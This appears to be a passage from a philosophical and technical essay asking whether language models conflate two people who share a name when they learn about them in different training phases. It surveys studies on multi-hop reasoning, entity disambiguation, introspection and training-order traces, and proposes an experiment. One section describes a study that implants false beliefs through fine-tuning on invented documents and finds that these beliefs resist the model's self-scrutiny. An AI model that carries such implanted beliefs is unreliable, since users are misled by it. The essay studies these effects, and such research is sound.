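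Stricter versions of this view require more than generality. Millière and Buckner describe one by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which the rule must also be logical and tend to preserve truth. The copying rule in the experiment with Ann and Sam is completely general, but it produces both valid and invalid conclusions. To show that a model had made an inference about Corvin, researchers would therefore have to test it when the two premises clearly concern different people. If it still combined the facts, it would be matching words. The case for calling this an inference would be much stronger if the model combined them only when nothing suggested that there were two Corvins.

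The model's written reasoning cannot show whether it equivocated either. Developers now train many models to write a series of steps before answering, but Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Some models even performed better after training on nonsensical steps. A model might therefore answer "yes" to the question about politicians and dyes through an internal process that did not use the three written sentences. If the words in those sentences referred to the chemist and the mayor, the sentences would still form an invalid argument, but that argument would not have led to the answer.

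## Whether models join facts from different phases and confuse things that share a name

To produce the false argument about Corvin, a model must join facts from two training phases and treat two people with the same name as one. Researchers have studied these two behaviors separately.

### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question can only be answered by combining two facts. Answering "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" requires knowing that Kevin's favourite language is Python and that Guido van Rossum created Python. Python is the bridge entity, because it links the two facts although the question doesn't mention it. "Where is the discoverer of the blue dye mayor?" has the same structure, with Corvin as the apparent bridge.

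Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, so that the answers could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts from all 693 triplets, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once directly and once with the intermediate step written out. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets for the test.

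The models answered these new questions with good accuracy when they wrote out their steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they could recall the separate facts perfectly. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was no more probable than a random city from the other answers.

In a variation that comes close to training in phases, Balesni and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on the facts about spouses, then on the facts about birthplaces, then on the two-hop questions, and went through these stages twice to limit forgetting. They were testing whether the models failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order, but reordering did not help. When the model wrote out its steps, however, it answered some of the questions, so it could join facts from different stages.

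The result most relevant to equivocation involves pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that connected fictional people with real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for the creator or release year of her favourite language, details the model could have learned only in pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. This is well above chance, and the model could recall the pretrained fact by itself only about 65% of the time. In these correct answers, the model joined a fact from fine-tuning to one from pretraining through only a shared name, such as "Scala".

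Suppose the sentence about Nadia had come from a company whose engineers use "Scala" for a language of their own. The text would be identical, so training on it would produce the same model, which would name Martin Odersky, the creator of the public Scala, just as often. Its answer would now be wrong. If the model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, it would have joined facts about two different languages. Balesni and colleagues did not consider this case, but no experiment is needed to know what the model would output. It is less clear how often real documents are so free of clues, since a company's own files would probably include details that are not true of the public language.

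### Current models

Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at joining facts without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which give a model more room to compute but no useful information. Without the added numbers, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%.

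In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five hops and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, two or three. One question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra still scored 70% and Sol scored zero. The test was informal and had only 24 questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

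Open models are less consistent. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) first checked that a model could state each fact separately, then asked questions that combined them. Without written reasoning, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron joined two facts from memory between 37% and 64% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant ones, all three models joined them every time.

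These newer tests use facts that models mostly learned in pretraining, so they show that models have become better at joining facts in general, not that they join facts from different phases. But models now do much of their work with written reasoning, which accounts for most gains in capability since GPT-4, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With written reasoning, the models of 2024 could already join facts they had learned separately in fine-tuning. So if a current model keeps two Corvins apart, the reason is unlikely to be that it can't combine what it has learned about them.

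### What makes two facts join

Experiments on small models suggest how a network joins facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a model from scratch on facts about invented symbols. Partway through a two-hop question, they replaced the model's internal state for the bridge entity with one recorded while it processed a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, the model usually answered wrongly after this swap. Later it usually answered correctly, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at the same time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to join facts as it comes to represent an entity the same way in every context.

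This has an implication for shared names that the experiment did not test. A model needs to represent a person similarly in different contexts to join facts about them, but it also needs to represent two people with the same name differently to keep them apart. If it can tell them apart only by the text around the name, then the more similar the articles about the two people are, the more likely it is to represent them as one person and join facts about them.

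But a shared representation was not enough. The model failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, not in a two-hop question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same with ordinary sentences. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled up to 99% of single facts about people who appeared only in separate biographies, but never answered more than 2% of two-hop questions about them. For people whose facts the pretraining text had also combined, accuracy on new two-hop questions reached 78%. A model that answers immediately may therefore avoid confusing a Corvin who appears in a few isolated articles with another Corvin.

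Zhang and colleagues overcame the failure with a "looped" design, which passes the network's output through the same layers a second time. Subramani suspects that looping also explains Astra's results. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped model to predict every word of its text, as developers train language models. The model failed almost every question whose bridge entity had not appeared in its two-hop training. How the best models join facts is therefore still unclear.

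Old knowledge can also shape what a model learns later, even when the model isn't asked to combine the two. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned models on arbitrary emblems for places in a fictional book, such as a crab for Paris and a zebra for Tokyo. The emblem depended on the continent, but the training text didn't mention this. The models often gave Munich a crab, which required using what they had learned about Munich in pretraining.

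Across eleven models and 70 such relations, this extension succeeded more often when a simple classifier could easily read the old fact from the model's internal state (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). The model's ability to state the old fact predicted success less well. The model's mistakes also tended to match the classifier's reading more often than what the model would have said before fine-tuning. So asking a model what it remembers about a name may not reveal which old facts will affect what it learns next.

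### Telling namesakes apart

Models usually separate things that share a name if the surrounding text helps. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, recorded the internal states of five models as they processed names in sentences. They scored how well these states grouped by entity, with 1 meaning that all mentions of each entity were grouped together and apart from everything else. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on names that several entities share, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities that have several names.

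The separation develops as the model processes the context. In the earliest layer of Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and the American state were mixed together, but by the eighth layer they were clearly separate. Over the same layers, the model's score on shared names rose from 0.38 to 0.87. The opposite mistake, treating one thing as two, as Paul did with *chat* and "cat", was more common when the names looked very different. For a Basque basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, the score was 0.5.

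A model can have separate internal states for two meanings and still use the wrong one. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (*To Know or Not To Know?*, 2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing, that each refer to a company and to something else. All the models could describe both meanings when told which to describe. Yet when the researchers asked whether a name could mean anything else, only Llama 3 answered yes for every name. When asked for a property that fitted just one meaning, such as a date of birth, the models picked the right meaning 85% of the time on average. This fell to about 75% when the question gave no further hint and required the meaning the model didn't favour, usually the less famous one.

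The models also failed to confirm answers they had just given. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether Disney the person was born on 5 December 1901, it answered no and then gave 5 December 1901 as the correct date.

Later models still make mistakes of this kind. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, the two names were written identically but belonged to different people, such as two individuals called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of these 25 decisions right. When Chen and Zhang added information from the sources about each person, the models got 24 right and declined to answer once.

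But a shared or similar name can also outweigh good evidence. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, correctly told ten pairs of people apart when given only their descriptions, but wrongly treated each pair as one person when Chen and Zhang put the names back. This is the best evidence here that a name can make a model confuse two people it would otherwise tell apart, though it comes from one small model, and the descriptions were in the prompt, not in the model's weights.

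### New facts that spread

Learning a new fact can also change a model's answers about unrelated things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted strange texts one at a time into the training of several models. One text ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

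To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared the probability of the keyword (here "vermilion") before and after training, in sentences on the same general theme that had no connection with the text:

*S* = average of *P*after(keyword | unrelated sentence) / *P*before(keyword | unrelated sentence)

If *S* is 1, the new text has had no effect on the unrelated sentences. Tests on 1,320 texts showed that the spread was predictable from how surprising the keyword was in the new text. The spread was much greater when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand.

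Removing a fact can have similar side effects. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much. The two facts share no names, but the model processes the two sentences in much the same way.

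Facts under one name can interfere with each other more directly. MEMIT, a technique for writing facts into a model's weights without ordinary training, stores each fact under a key that depends on its subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) shows that the technique works less well when many of the new facts share a subject name, such as "John Smith", because it tries to store them all under the same key. Developers do not normally add knowledge this way, but when they do, a later fact about a name could damage an earlier one and leave the model unable to join the two.

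None of these effects is an equivocation, because a model that calls sand vermilion hasn't drawn a conclusion from two premises. But spreading could produce the same false sentence as joining facts. After training on enough articles about mayors, a model might call many people mayors, including a chemist whose name never appeared in those articles. An experiment on Corvin would have to rule this out.

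### Words whose use has changed

Studies of how words change meaning over time tend not to test this directly, because they keep text from different periods apart. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025), for example, recommends training a separate model on each period and comparing them. This is a good way to find words that have changed, but it doesn't show what happens in a model trained on both periods.

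*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words temporary definitions in the prompt, as a contract might, and found that the ordinary meaning interfered to some extent in all eleven model settings. The models clearly kept the old meaning alongside the new one, but no second training phase was involved.

The closest case to a change between phases concerns the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured what year models treat as the present by asking them directly and by checking whether they used the past or the future tense for events in a given year. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year close to the end of the post-training data. But changes that easily altered the direct answer had much less effect on tense. The researchers trace the use of tense to pretraining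 and the direct answer to post-training.

This resembles cohabitation, since something from the earlier phase persists alongside something from the later one and the two can conflict. A model whose developers had updated only its direct answer might say that it is 2027 but describe events of 2026 as still to come. However, "the current year" is more like "here" than like "water", so such a mismatch would not show that an ordinary name or general term can have two contents in one model.

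### An experiment with two Corvins

Most of the confusions in these studies are closer to the argument about Henry the rabbit than to Peter's. The difference between Apple the company and apple the fruit appears throughout a model's training text, and the prompt included the sources that separate the two people called Oghul Qaimish. A model that confused either pair already had the information it needed to tell them apart. None of these studies trained a model on text about one bearer of a name and then on text about another, with no sign of the change.

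The following design is a proposal that combines parts of the published experiments:

1. Invent several hundred surnames and give each of them two bearers, such as a chemist who discovered a dye and a mayor of a port.
2. Continue the pretraining of an existing model on articles about one bearer of each name, and then on articles about the other. For half the names, start with the mayor.
3. For half the names, use distinctive text, which places the two people in different countries and centuries. For the rest, use matched text, which contains nothing to show that they are not the same person. Keep the articles equally long in both conditions.
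4. Test whether the model can still state each fact separately, as Detkov and colleagues did, and leave out any name for which it can't.
5. Ask a question that doesn't contain the name, such as "Did the discoverer of this dye ever hold public office, and if so, where?" Ask it with and without written steps, and allow the model to say that it doesn't know.
6. Count the false joint conclusions, meaning the answers that give the chemist the mayor's job.

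Some of the invented people should have different surnames, so that the chemist is Corvin and the mayor is Halsey. If the model gives Corvin Halsey's job, it is guessing or the new facts are spreading, and the researchers can subtract the rate of these errors from the rate they find when the surnames match. For another group of names, both sets of articles should be mixed in a single phase. Comparing this group with the others would show whether training on the facts at different times makes any difference.

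The matched condition doesn't need a separate comparison with names that belong to one person, because identical articles about a chemist who became a mayor would give the same model. The rate at which it wrongly joins facts about two people is therefore also the rate at which it would correctly join facts about one. What matters is how this rate compares with the rate for distinctive text:

| False joint conclusions with distinctive text | False joint conclusions with matched text | Most likely explanation |
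|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | The model can't join these facts, or is cautious about joining facts from different articles |
| Few | Many | The model joins facts unless something in the text separates the two people |
| Many | Many | The model joins any facts that share a name, whatever the text says |

The second row would be the closest parallel to Peter, while in the third the model would only be matching words.

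Whether the model writes out its reasoning will probably matter, because Balesni and colleagues' models could not join two separately fine-tuned facts without writing out the steps. Forgetting may be a greater obstacle. If the second phase makes the model forget the dye, few names will be left to count. Repeating some of the earlier articles during the second phase would help, but it would also make the phases less distinct, so the researchers should run the experiment both with and without repeated articles.

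The researchers should also run a version with general terms. Two invented laboratories could use the same technical word for different materials, with each laboratory's reports in a different training phase. The researchers would then count how often the model applied one laboratory's safety rule to the other's material.

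## Whether a model could detect the equivocation

Peter cannot find out by reflection that his word "water" has two contents. For a model, the closest counterpart of reflection is reasoning from its weights and the text in its context, with no new information about the world or its training data. The model may not search the web, consult a database or ask the user how many Corvins there are. We can call what it learns under these restrictions a priori knowledge.

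This sense is broader than the one philosophers apply to Peter, because it lets a model use the empirical knowledge stored in its weights, such as dates and places. A person who works something out from remembered dates is relying on past experience. But if a model cannot discover an equivocation even with all its stored knowledge, it cannot discover it by introspection alone either.

Researchers who study introspection in models use a narrower standard. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. The dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output does not pass. The model must also register the state before describing it, rather than just produce a word that the state makes more likely. A model that wrote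 out the argument about Corvin, reread it and spotted the problem would fail the internality requirement. It would still have found the problem without new information, as a person does when checking an argument on paper.

An equivocation could come to light in three ways:

| Kind of detection | What it requires | Counterpart in Peter's story |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing at once | The model registers a difference between two uses of a name as it combines them | Peter senses that "water" has shifted |
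| Self-questioning | The model recalls what else it has stored about the name and looks for conflicts | Peter goes over his memories of both planets |
| Outside detection | Someone else examines the training records or the model's internal states | The people who moved Peter consult their travel log |

Only noticing at once and self-questioning would give the model a priori knowledge.

### Traces of a training phase

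Two bodies of training text almost never look exactly alike, whereas philosophers can stipulate that Peter's two planets do. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, took three large collections of web pages that developers had drawn from the same archive and filtered in similar ways. They trained a small language model to identify which collection a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Choosing between only two of the collections, it scored about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

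Only some of the clues were in the formatting. The classifier still scored 83% when another model reworded the passages but kept their layout, and 66% when the rewording also removed most of the formatting. The differences survived training, since the classifier could tell from a model's generated text which collection the model had learned from.

The articles about the chemist and the articles about the mayor would therefore probably differ in style even if none contained a date or first name. It is as if everything on Twin Earth had a faint tint that Peter could not see but an instrument could measure.

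A model's internal states can also reflect when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with invented ones such as "sjdhf" so the model could not draw on its pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. Afterwards they recorded its internal states as it processed a new question about each name. The average states for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A probe, a simple classifier that takes internal states as input, distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After thirty more rounds of training the model on all six groups mixed together, the probe was still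 about 63% accurate, against 50% for guessing.

In that test each name belonged to a single stage, whereas "Corvin" appears in both. A further test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is closer to the Corvin case. Every name appeared in two stages, with different questions about it in each, and the probe had to identify the stage in which the model had seen a given question. Its accuracy fell to about 60%, and mixed training removed the trace completely. So the trace was weakest when the same name came with a different fact in each phase, as an equivocation requires.

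Even a strong trace of this sort would show when or where the model learned a fact, not whom the fact is about. If a chemist became a mayor, articles about his two careers could easily appear in different phases and styles, though they are about the same man. Clues that usually work might be enough for Struble's translucency, which requires only that a thinker can avoid equivocation in normal surroundings, but they are not enough for transparency, which allows no exceptions.

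### How much a trace is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a trace falls short of knowledge. Let *D* mean that two uses of a name differ in reference, and let *S* mean that the model's internal state contains some signal of a difference. Then:

*P*(*D* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *D*) · *P*(*D*) / [*P*(*S* | *D*) · *P*(*D*) + *P*(*S* | not *D*) · *P*(not *D*)]

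Suppose, purely for illustration, that when a model joins two facts through a shared name, the name differs in reference 2% of the time. Suppose also that the signal is present in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the rest. The probability of a difference, given the signal, is then:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

Out of 10,000 joined facts, 200 involve a name with two bearers. The signal is present in 180 of those 200 and in 490 of the other 9,800, so almost three in four alarms are false, even though the signal is far better than most that researchers have found. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the signal would have to be over 49 times as common in cases with two bearers as in the others, and here it is only 18 times as common.

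If the phases are perfectly matched, the signal is equally likely whether or not the name has changed its reference. If it is present in 90% of both kinds of case, the probability of a change given the signal is 0.018 / 0.90, or 2%. This is the same as the probability before considering the signal, however clearly the model registers it.

The same arithmetic applies to a signal that indicates only the phase in which a model learned a fact. Suppose that 30% of joined facts come from two different phases, and these include every case in which the name has two bearers. Even a perfectly reliable signal that the facts about Corvin came from different phases would raise the probability of two Corvins only from 2% to about 7%, because most joined facts from different phases still concern one person.

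These calculations assume that the model knows how common each kind of case is. Peter has no idea how often people are moved between planets, and no reason to wonder. A model may know more, since it will have learned from its training text that people share surnames, that laboratories use technical words differently, and perhaps that developers train models in phases. This makes it more like Faria's man in the yard, who knew that his neighbour bred golden retrievers. The model could reasonably be more careful with "Smith" than with "Corvin". But it can't tell from general knowledge about names which of its own inferences has gone wrong. At 27% a careful reasoner should ask the user or hedge the conclusion, but does not yet know that the two contents differ.

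### Noticing at once

To notice an equivocation as it happened, a model would have to register a signal of it, not just contain one. Lindsey tested something similar by recording the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model and adding that pattern while the model processed unrelated text. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought this way and asked whether the model detected one. After Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to concern loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. More capable models have since replaced both.

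The ability to notice an injected concept seems to depend on how developers train a model after pretraining. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), base models lack this ability, and it appears after training on pairs of better and worse responses but not after training on examples of good responses alone. A model that had only two phases of pretraining would then be unable to notice an injected concept, much less that "Corvin" had a second referent.

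Models that detect an injected concept often cannot identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer for detection, but named the concept correctly in only 14% at the best layer for naming. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. When they made the model output the concept word earlier in the conversation, it named the concept much more often but detected the injection only slightly more often. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then infers, or makes up, what it was.

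Neither model reported an injection when there was none. The detections still call for some caution, because at one setting Qwen also said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence about content. In its main test, researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model and stopped the injection before asking about it. The visible conversation was the same with or without the injection, yet under some prompts the model's answers carried information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected concept may make its own name more probable without the model recognising anything. Either way, detecting an equivocation requires comparing two concepts, which is harder than reporting one.

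A test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. The researchers showed three models ten labelled words, disturbed the internal state at one word or at none, and asked each model which word, if any, was affected. Averaged over different sets of labels, the models picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other where it locates the change. When the researchers reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to report no change, even though the second group still carried the location.

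False alarms make such a test less useful for detecting rare events. Gemma 3 12B, the best of the three models, reported a disturbance in about 12% of the trials that had none. If only 2% of trials contained a disturbance, at most about one in ten of Gemma's reports would name the right word. These figures come from the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

A model can also fail to report a state that strongly affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected "pain" states that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could still read where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

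Training can likewise give a model access to the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned about invented names in two stages and fine-tuned it to say which stage a name came from. It then answered correctly for about 80% of the names left out of the fine-tuning. It is as if someone told Peter which planet each of thousands of his memories came from, and he found that he could sort most of the others himself. But the labels gave the model new information about its training data, so it did not acquire the ability a priori. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model can ever use the trace without such training.

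*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have better access to their own states than an outside observer. One experiment it describes found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

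Another reason to doubt that these results carry over to Corvin is that an injected concept disturbs a model that is otherwise working normally, which gives the model something unusual to detect. When a model recalls that Corvin discovered a dye and that Corvin is a mayor, nothing has disturbed it. Ordinary training put both facts in its weights, so recalling them should be no more unusual than recalling two facts about one person. Nobody has yet run the experiment with two Corvins, so we don't know whether a model would detect anything.

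### Questioning stored knowledge

A model that misses the equivocation at first might still catch it by checking what other information it has about Corvin. If the training text was distinctive, the model may recall that the chemist died in 1871 and that the mayor took office in 2015, and infer that they are two people. Ordinary reasoning about dates is enough for this, so the model need not inspect its own concepts.

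The method depends on recalling facts about both people, and a better-known bearer of a name can keep a model from recalling the other. Sedova and colleagues found this problem even when a question stated which meaning of a name it was about. The models they tested answered about the stated meaning 99% of the time when it was the one they favoured, but only 85% of the time when it was not. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation, not a person. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But if the second phase contained far more articles about the mayor, a model asked to tell everything it knew about Corvin might still leave out the chemist.

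Models are also poor at finding false beliefs that fit with the rest of what they have learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They then told the model it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced its acceptance of the claims. The model also kept most of the beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. It gave up claims that plainly conflicted with basic science, such as a false law of gravity, more easily.

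Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable, but the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on its false beliefs. In one case the model wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still answered 450°F.

In one way, the error in the Corvin case should be harder to detect than the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted. A model could in principle reject a planted claim by checking it against other knowledge. But it is true that Corvin the chemist discovered a dye and that Corvin the mayor runs a port, so a model that examined these beliefs one at a time would be right to keep both. The error arises only when the model combines them, and with matched text, no third fact contradicts the result.

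Slocum and colleagues also looked for the planted false claims in a model's internal states. Their probes distinguished most of these claims from true statements, but missed the most plausible ones. They add that a difference in internal states does not show that the model disbelieves the claim, because it might reflect only the style of the invented documents. A difference between a model's two uses of "Corvin" might likewise reflect only style.

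### Whether it helps to write the reasoning out

Written reasoning might seem to offer a better check, because it lets a model read its argument as a critic would. The best evidence on equivocation that is visible in the text comes from LoFa, a benchmark that Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present in *Truth or Sophistry?*. They first ask a model a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answers correctly and does not accept a wrong answer that is stated without argument, they give it up to three fallacious arguments for that wrong answer and ask again after each. One argument against oxygen, the correct answer, equivocates on "abundant". It uses the word to mean "present by itself", which would rule out oxygen because the oxygen in the crust is bound up in rocks and water.

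After all three arguments from equivocation, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer 87% of the time, GPT-4 80% and Llama 3.1 405B only 29%. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but size made little difference for equivocation, where the 8B, 70B and 405B versions scored 26%, 20% and 29%. All of these models are now old, and the scores measure how often a model kept its answer, not how often it detected the flaw in the argument. A model can keep a confident answer about oxygen without detecting that "abundant" has changed its meaning, but when asked about Corvin it has no correct answer to keep.

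Shen and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its scores against most kinds of fallacy by 7% to 13% on one set of questions. In LoFa, however, the text contains everything a reader needs to catch the shift. The argument redefines "abundant", and a careful reader can compare the new definition with the question. The written argument about Corvin uses the same name twice and gives no sign that the name has two bearers, so reading it more slowly would not help.

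Writing out the steps could even make the mistake more likely. Sakata and colleagues found that models use context to separate things that share a name. Once the model has written "Corvin discovered a blue dye", that sentence is part of the context for the next mention of Corvin. A surname repeated within a few lines of ordinary text nearly always refers to one person, and a model will have learned to read it that way. Models like those of Balesni and colleagues would probably not reach the false conclusion without written steps.

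Written reasoning should be more useful if the model writes more than the argument requires. It could replace the bare name with descriptions, such as "the Corvin who discovered the dye" and "the Corvin who is mayor". This would raise the question of whether they are the same person, whereas before the model had simply relied on the name. Faria's man in the yard would have faced a similar question if he had thought of Tuesday's dog and Friday's dog. The model might be able to answer the question from its stored knowledge if the text is distinctive, but not if it is matched. In that case, it could still make its conclusion conditional: if these two are the same person, then someone who discovered a dye is the mayor of a port.

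That conditional is true however many Corvins there are, so a model that stopped there would not have equivocated. But taking this precaution with every word, including those in the descriptions, would start a regress like the one Brown raised against hidden premises. So the model needs a way to choose which names to take it with, and its general knowledge of which names people share is probably its best guide.

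### Detection from outside

People with the training records have resources that neither Peter nor the model has. The simplest is a set of copies of the model saved during training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), for example, tracks when a model acquires facts by testing 105 saved versions, from early pretraining to the finished model. A developer could ask each saved copy about the dye and the port to find out roughly when the model learned each fact.

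Training order can be detected even without saved copies. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the finding that models remember recent training text better than older text. They tested whether models gave higher probabilities to passages that came later in the training record. The effect was clear even though the developers had shuffled the passages, and even after other people had fine-tuned the models further. In all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models, a correlation this strong between probability and training order would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. But the pattern shows up only over many passages, because the probabilities of single passages vary too much. The test could show that a model had trained on the two sets of articles in a certain order, but not when it learned one particular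 fact about Corvin.

Someone who has copies of the model from before and after a phase can also compare their internal states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking, the differences between the two copies' internal states reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent that could see these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The model cannot make this comparison because it has no access to its earlier weights, just as Peter has no copy of his mind from before the journey.

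All of these methods establish that the model learned about the dye in one phase and about the port in another. To find out whether the facts concern one person, the developer would have to read the articles. If the articles are distinctive, reading them will settle the question. But if the two sets match perfectly, the developer will know no more than the model does, even after reading every word. The developer could then only trace the articles to their publishers and ask who each Corvin was.
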